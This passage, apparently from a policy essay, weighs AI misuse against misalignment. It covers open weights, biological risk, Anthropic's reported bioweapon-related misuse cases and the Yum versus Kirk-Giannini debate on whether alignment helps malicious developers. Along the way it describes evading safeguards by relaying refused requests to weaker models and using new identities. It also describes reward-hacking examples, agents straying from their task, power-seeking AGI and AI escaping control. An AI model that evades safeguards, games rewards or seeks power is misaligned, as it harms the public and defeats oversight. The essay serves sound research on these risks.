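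Either arrangement would suit a large hospital group or an electricity company. A small business is unlikely to qualify for one and may not own the hardware for the other, so open models on rented computers may be its only option. Still, we can't tell from one incident how often closed models refuse legitimate defenders. The agents in this attack also came from OpenAI's internal tests, which used reduced safeguards, so neither open weights nor ordinary customer access caused it.

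### Why biology is different

Once someone has fixed a program, every user can copy the fix at almost no cost, whereas people have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and then give it to one person at a time.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. In their analysis, extra effort eventually favours defenders if they can block any attack they have fully prepared for, and can in time prepare for all of them. This condition is harder to meet for pathogens than for software, because a programmer can usually remove a known flaw but a doctor may have no cure for a known virus. Protective equipment and disease monitoring work against many pathogens at once, including unknown ones, so governments that invested in them would make biology more like software.

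Slow defence also changes the result of Commey's formula. Suppose governments need two years on average to prepare, and adversaries find substitutes at the same rate as before. Even if one developer withheld its model forever, defenders would be ready first only 34% of the time. If other developers also withheld similar models and the adversaries' average wait rose to four years, this would rise to 67%. In biology, then, withholding models could help defenders a lot if several companies agreed to do it, but helps little if one company acts alone.

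Restricting access probably also hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Millions of organisations have to protect their own software, but relatively few laboratories develop vaccines, and an AI developer can check the identity of those laboratories.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they meant to cause harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic saw about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts in one 30-day period. The same research can help make a vaccine or a weapon, so nobody can tell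 how many of these efforts were dangerous.

The cases offer some evidence about how fast determined users find substitutes. One request for help came through an outside platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it on to models with weaker safeguards. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that Anthropic banned the accounts but the operator later returned with new identities. In another case, Anthropic's filters kept a researcher from its more capable models, and the researcher carried on with weaker ones. Restrictions thus reduced the quality of the help even where they did not end it. Commey's model leaves out such partial effects, because a group in it has either an adequate substitute or none.

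Anthropic could detect these projects partly because Claude runs on computers the company controls, as CBS News points out. Developers cannot monitor downloaded copies of open models this way, so the absence of reported cases involving open models is no evidence that they are safer.

No major terrorist attack has yet tested these arguments. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026), Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues consider how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first such attack. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may happen. Falsifiable predictions are useful here because supporters of openness and of restriction will probably both claim that the attack supports them.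 One attack could test these predictions, but it wouldn't show how often to expect such attacks.

### What would settle the question

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Benchmark scores cannot replace these measurements. The most useful measurements differ between the two fields.

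| Question | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do attackers find a substitute? | time until a criminal group that loses access gets equally good results elsewhere | how often users whom one model refuses get equally good help from another |
| How fast do defenders protect people? | time from the report of a flaw to an installed repair | time from the detection of a new pathogen to the delivery of protection |
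| What do opportunists gain? | successful attacks by people who could not have carried them out before | how much a model helps novices with harmless tasks that need similar skills |
| What do refusals cost defenders? | how often closed models block incident responders, and for how long | how much legitimate research they block, and whether identity checks solve this |

In computer security, a developer could test the effect of wider access by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of the open-source projects that want it and making the others wait three months. Researchers would then compare how many serious flaws each group had repaired, how many users had installed the repairs, and how many break-ins followed. If the group with early access did much better, that would be good evidence for giving defenders wide access. If both groups repaired few flaws, paying maintainers would help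 more than giving them a better model.

The case for publishing the weights would also require defenders to repair more than half of the flaws they find, and to do it before attackers can use the same model. AISI found in July that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so defenders have little time for these repairs.

Nobody can run such an experiment with biological attacks, and waiting for real attacks would provide too little evidence, too late. Even if attacks happened once a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of none in three years. Governments therefore have to rely on trials with harmless tasks. If novices with a model do no better than novices with textbooks and a search engine, publishing the model adds little danger. If they do much better, developers should withhold the weights at least until vaccines and other protection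 can reach people faster than a pathogen spreads.

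## Does better alignment make malicious developers more dangerous?

Publishing a method for aligning AI could give criminals a more obedient tool, much as publishing a model's weights can give them a more capable one. Dr. Evil, the villain in Russell's example, might willingly use the safe design method if it made the machine follow orders. Philosophers disagree about whether progress on alignment could therefore make the world less safe.

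### Agents that people can instruct in English

The dispute began when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language agents are much easier to align than other kinds of AI system. A language agent is a program built around a large language model, with files that record its beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Researchers put several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking other residents for votes. By the evening the whole town was discussing Sam's chances.

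Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three problems:

- **Rewarding the wrong thing.** Researchers wanted an AI system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It turned the brick upside down. A developer could simply tell a language agent what to do in English.
- **Learning the wrong goal.** Another system learned to open chests in a game with few keys. In a new game with plenty of keys, it went on collecting more than it needed. A language model already knows that spare keys are useless.
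- **Hidden reasons.** People can't read a network's reasons in its weights, but they can read a language agent's written plans.

To estimate the benefit, they start from Carlsmith's 2021 report. If AI as capable as humans arrives, Carlsmith puts a 40% chance on aligned systems being much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones. In that case, he gives a 65% chance that some systems seek power on a large scale, then a 40% chance that humanity permanently loses control, and a 95% chance that this is an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its future). Multiplying these gives about 10%. If language agents cut the first and third figures by 90% and the second by half, the total would fall to 0.05%. Cutting the first and third by half and the second by a quarter would reduce it to 1.9%.

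The larger cut now looks too optimistic. Many current agents write out their plans, but developers also train them with rewards, which brings back the first problem. The Hugging Face break-in shows that such agents can still stray from their task. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also left out catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

### Yum's argument from easy alignment

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents make alignment easier and argues that this is a danger:

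1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
3. If so, people are more likely to build harmful AI systems, and language agents will probably do more harm than good.
4. Therefore, language agents make harmful AI systems more likely and will probably do more harm than good.

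Yum sees the same conflict in any method that makes AI easier to align. Guest and colleagues had already called a version of it the "bad principal problem".

The first premise comes from Yum's opponents, and the second seems to follow from it, since harmful intentions are human intentions too. Such intentions need not be malicious. Yum's examples include reckless teenagers, people who give orders while drunk, and a well-meaning person who builds an AI for a political party without knowing that criminals run it.

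One of the third premise's two claims is that better alignment makes harmful systems more likely. Armies, police states and criminals already want such systems, and a system that follows orders is more useful to them. An organisation that wants to make a biological weapon may hesitate to use AI for fear of an unintended error. If it can read the system's plans, it may feel safe enough to proceed. Even a false belief that alignment is easy could tempt people to try building harmful systems.

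Yum gives three reasons for the other claim, that the harm outweighs the benefit. First, a biological weapon could end humanity, but no benefit of AI guarantees that humanity survives. Second, honest developers have to wait for tests and approvals, while criminals don't. Third, benefits take constant work to maintain because new cancers and new crimes keep appearing, whereas a new weapon is very hard to get rid of.

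Yum doubts that restricting language agents to responsible users would work, because hackers and insiders steal software and malicious people can pretend to be responsible. Built-in refusals are also easy to get around. But Yum calls giving up language agents "too rash a takeaway" and recommends separate measures against dangerous people and dangerous systems.

### Kirk-Giannini's reply

In the reply *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that reducing misalignment may sometimes increase that danger, and rejects only the conclusion that alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall.

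Its first objection is that Yum doesn't compare a world that adopts an alignment method with one where AI research continues at its normal pace without it. Yum lists seven good and seven bad outcomes of powerful aligned AI, including better cancer detection, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Most of these depend on better computer vision and language models, which will probably arrive anyway. The argument should therefore rest on how much alignment changes the likelihood and value of each outcome.

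Commercial pressure strengthens this objection. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so companies would train models to do so even without help from safety researchers. Criminals can already download fairly obedient models, such as GLM-5.2.

Kirk-Giannini also objects that the list includes advanced biological weapons but leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is what language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum argues elsewhere that misaligned systems often make harmless mistakes, as when a program meant to write Christmas carols produced nonsense, while an AI aligned with a murderer's goals would reliably try to kill. Kirk-Giannini finds such examples unconvincing because people who fear misalignment worry about advanced systems that pursue unintended goals competently. The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection, since the agents' attack was unintended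 and skilful.

To reach the pessimistic conclusion, Yum would have to show that alignment adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes from misalignment. Suppose that a method lowers the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by *m* and raises the chance of a deliberate one by *d*. If the two catastrophes would do harm *M* and *D*, the method makes the world less safe only when

*d* × *D* > *m* × *M*

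With Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's more modest cuts, *m* is about eight percentage points. If both catastrophes would be equally bad, better alignment would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of a deliberate one by more than eight points, or by more than 0.8 points if Carlsmith's 10% is ten times too high. So the less someone worries about misalignment, the more seriously they should take Yum's argument. Scott Alexander thinks it would already be a success if anyone at all could control a superintelligence, which makes sense only if losing control is the greater danger. Neither Yum nor Kirk-Giannini estimates *d*, so their exchange leaves the central question open, but Yum makes the stronger claim and so has the burden of proof.

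### Why both dangers may be severe

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) take both dangers seriously. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually all mental work.

They expect a misaligned AGI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. One objection is that more specialised actions may serve a particular goal better. They answer that an AGI could do both, just as people who need water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways. Another objection is that an AGI might follow a collection of learned habits without consistently pursuing any goal. But training favours useful habits, and seeking power may be one of them. They would still consider misaligned AGI very dangerous even if both objections succeeded, and they compare it to the arrival of superintelligent aliens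 whose intentions nobody can predict.

An aligned AGI could let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that this danger follows from the definition of alignment, because a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger depends on whose goals the AGI serves. Unlike an AGI aligned with every being that matters morally, one aligned only with its owner would give no weight to anyone else's interests.

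Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe several approaches that could, in principle, reduce misalignment without making misuse more likely. Besides including everyone's interests, developers could give a system limited goals. For example, "have fun tonight" gives it less reason to seek extreme power than "maximize pleasure". Developers could also build systems that follow habits rather than plan, although they expect any real AGI to be able to plan.

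They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares people's goals at one moment, while a dynamically aligned system changes its goals whenever theirs change. Static alignment makes long-term misuse harder, because the system may stop cooperating when its owner adopts a new plan. But it increases the risk of misalignment, since the developers may be unable to correct a mistake.

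Current alignment techniques could help people who want to misuse AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI usually train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The harmlessness training protects against misuse, but users can often get around it and still benefit from the helpfulness. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a network to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it can just as easily make a model dishonest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could make harmful systems easier to train.

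Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. They favour more work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, and on AI control, which limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. Both seem less useful to someone who wants to give a system harmful goals.

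### Obeying a commander or acting on values

In this debate, *alignment* can mean obedience to the person in command, or it can mean value alignment, where a system acts on a set of values and refuses orders that conflict with them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual definition doesn't specify whose values an AI system should follow. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) calls it a paradox that a value-aligned system may say "no" to an explicit order.

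Suppose a customer of an AI company wants to shut down a country's power grid in midwinter. An obedient system will look for flaws in the grid's software and carry out the attack. A system aligned with ordinary human values will refuse, because people would freeze. A better alignment method would make this refusal harder to get around, so Yum's second premise fails in this case.

Now suppose that the plotter runs a laboratory and uses the same method. The developer chooses the values, so the plotter trains the system to believe that the government is evil and that removing it justifies a winter without electricity. The system then attacks the grid because of its values. If the plotter reconsiders and orders it to stop, it may refuse, whereas an obedient system would have stopped. A better method would also make that refusal harder to overcome.

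| The plotter | Obedient system | Value-aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| uses another company's system | attacks | refuses |
| trains a system from scratch | attacks, but stops when told to | attacks, and may refuse to stop |
| retrains a downloaded model | attacks, but stops when told to | refuses until retraining replaces its values |

Value alignment protects people from malicious users but not from a malicious developer. It would help against someone who retrains a downloaded model only if the original values were hard to remove, and the safeguards in today's open models are usually easy to remove. The method could include a list of forbidden values, but a developer who controls the training code could delete the list.

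Developers and governments already use alignment techniques to impose values that many users would reject. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to test models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. The same training that teaches a model to withhold instructions for making a bomb can also teach it to withhold facts about a massacre.

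Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from xAI's Grok that he disagreed with. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. Some of the changes led to the "MechaHitler" episode. A better alignment method could have prevented that episode while making the intended political slant more reliable. This supports Yum's argument, because crude techniques currently limit how precisely a developer can impose an agenda.

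Ball and Hackemann nevertheless oppose stopping alignment research, partly because AI systems are becoming more autonomous. They want independent auditors to see how companies align their models, and public tests that can reveal what a model suppresses even if the company doesn't help. They also want enough competing models that users can switch. These measures could expose a biased public chatbot, but they would do little about a private system that someone builds for an attack.

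### When the plotter could lose control

A working alignment method would make a malicious developer's plan more likely to succeed, but it would also prevent the loss of control that Russell feared.

Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and the plotter's system succeeds 10% of the time without the method and 90% of the time with it. Without the method, the system also has a 0.1% chance of escaping control and killing all eight billion people. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives the average death tolls in the table. The figures are invented, and the last two rows each change one assumption.

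| Situation | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| The system could escape | about 8 million | 9,000 |
| The system is too weak to escape | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| The system could escape, and the plotter wants to kill everyone | about 800 million | 7.2 billion |

In the first case, the method would save lives on average unless it encouraged almost 900 times as many people to attempt such attacks. In the other two cases, the method makes the plotter more dangerous. Yum's argument is therefore strongest for AI too weak to escape human control and for the rare person who wants to kill everyone. Kirk-Giannini's reply is strongest for very powerful AI in the hands of people with limited aims. Most criminals and dictators have limited aims, because they want money or power and need other people alive to get it.

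### What each view means for policy

If Yum is right, governments should treat a method for aligning AI as they treat other research that can help both doctors and weapon makers. Before publishing a new technique, researchers would check whether it gives attackers finer control, and funders would prefer techniques that don't. Governments would also need to keep model weights and large computing clusters away from malicious developers before the method became easy to use. Keeping the method secret would be a mistake, because careless developers need it too, and Yum doubts such secrets last.

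If Kirk-Giannini is right, researchers should publish the method as soon as it works, and governments should help every developer adopt it. Any delay would probably cause more harm from accidents than it would prevent from misuse. Governments would still have to deal with malicious people, but they could use separate measures such as controls on weapons materials.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend social measures that make sense on either view, because they reduce one danger without increasing the other:

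- less racing between companies and between countries, and a slowdown of the most dangerous work
- independent risk assessments before release
- clear liability for harm
- compulsory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use
- rules that make sellers of computing power check who their customers are.

They leave open whether publishing weights belongs with these measures, because it may reduce one danger while increasing the other.

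Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want safety tests to consider what designers and thieves could do with a model, since most attention goes to what users could do. Companies should disclose enough about training to show how they balance their own interests against those of users and the public. Requiring this disclosure would make it harder for an established company to hide harmful values in a product. A developer working in secret would ignore the requirement, so governments would still depend on controlling access to weights and chips to stop that developer.
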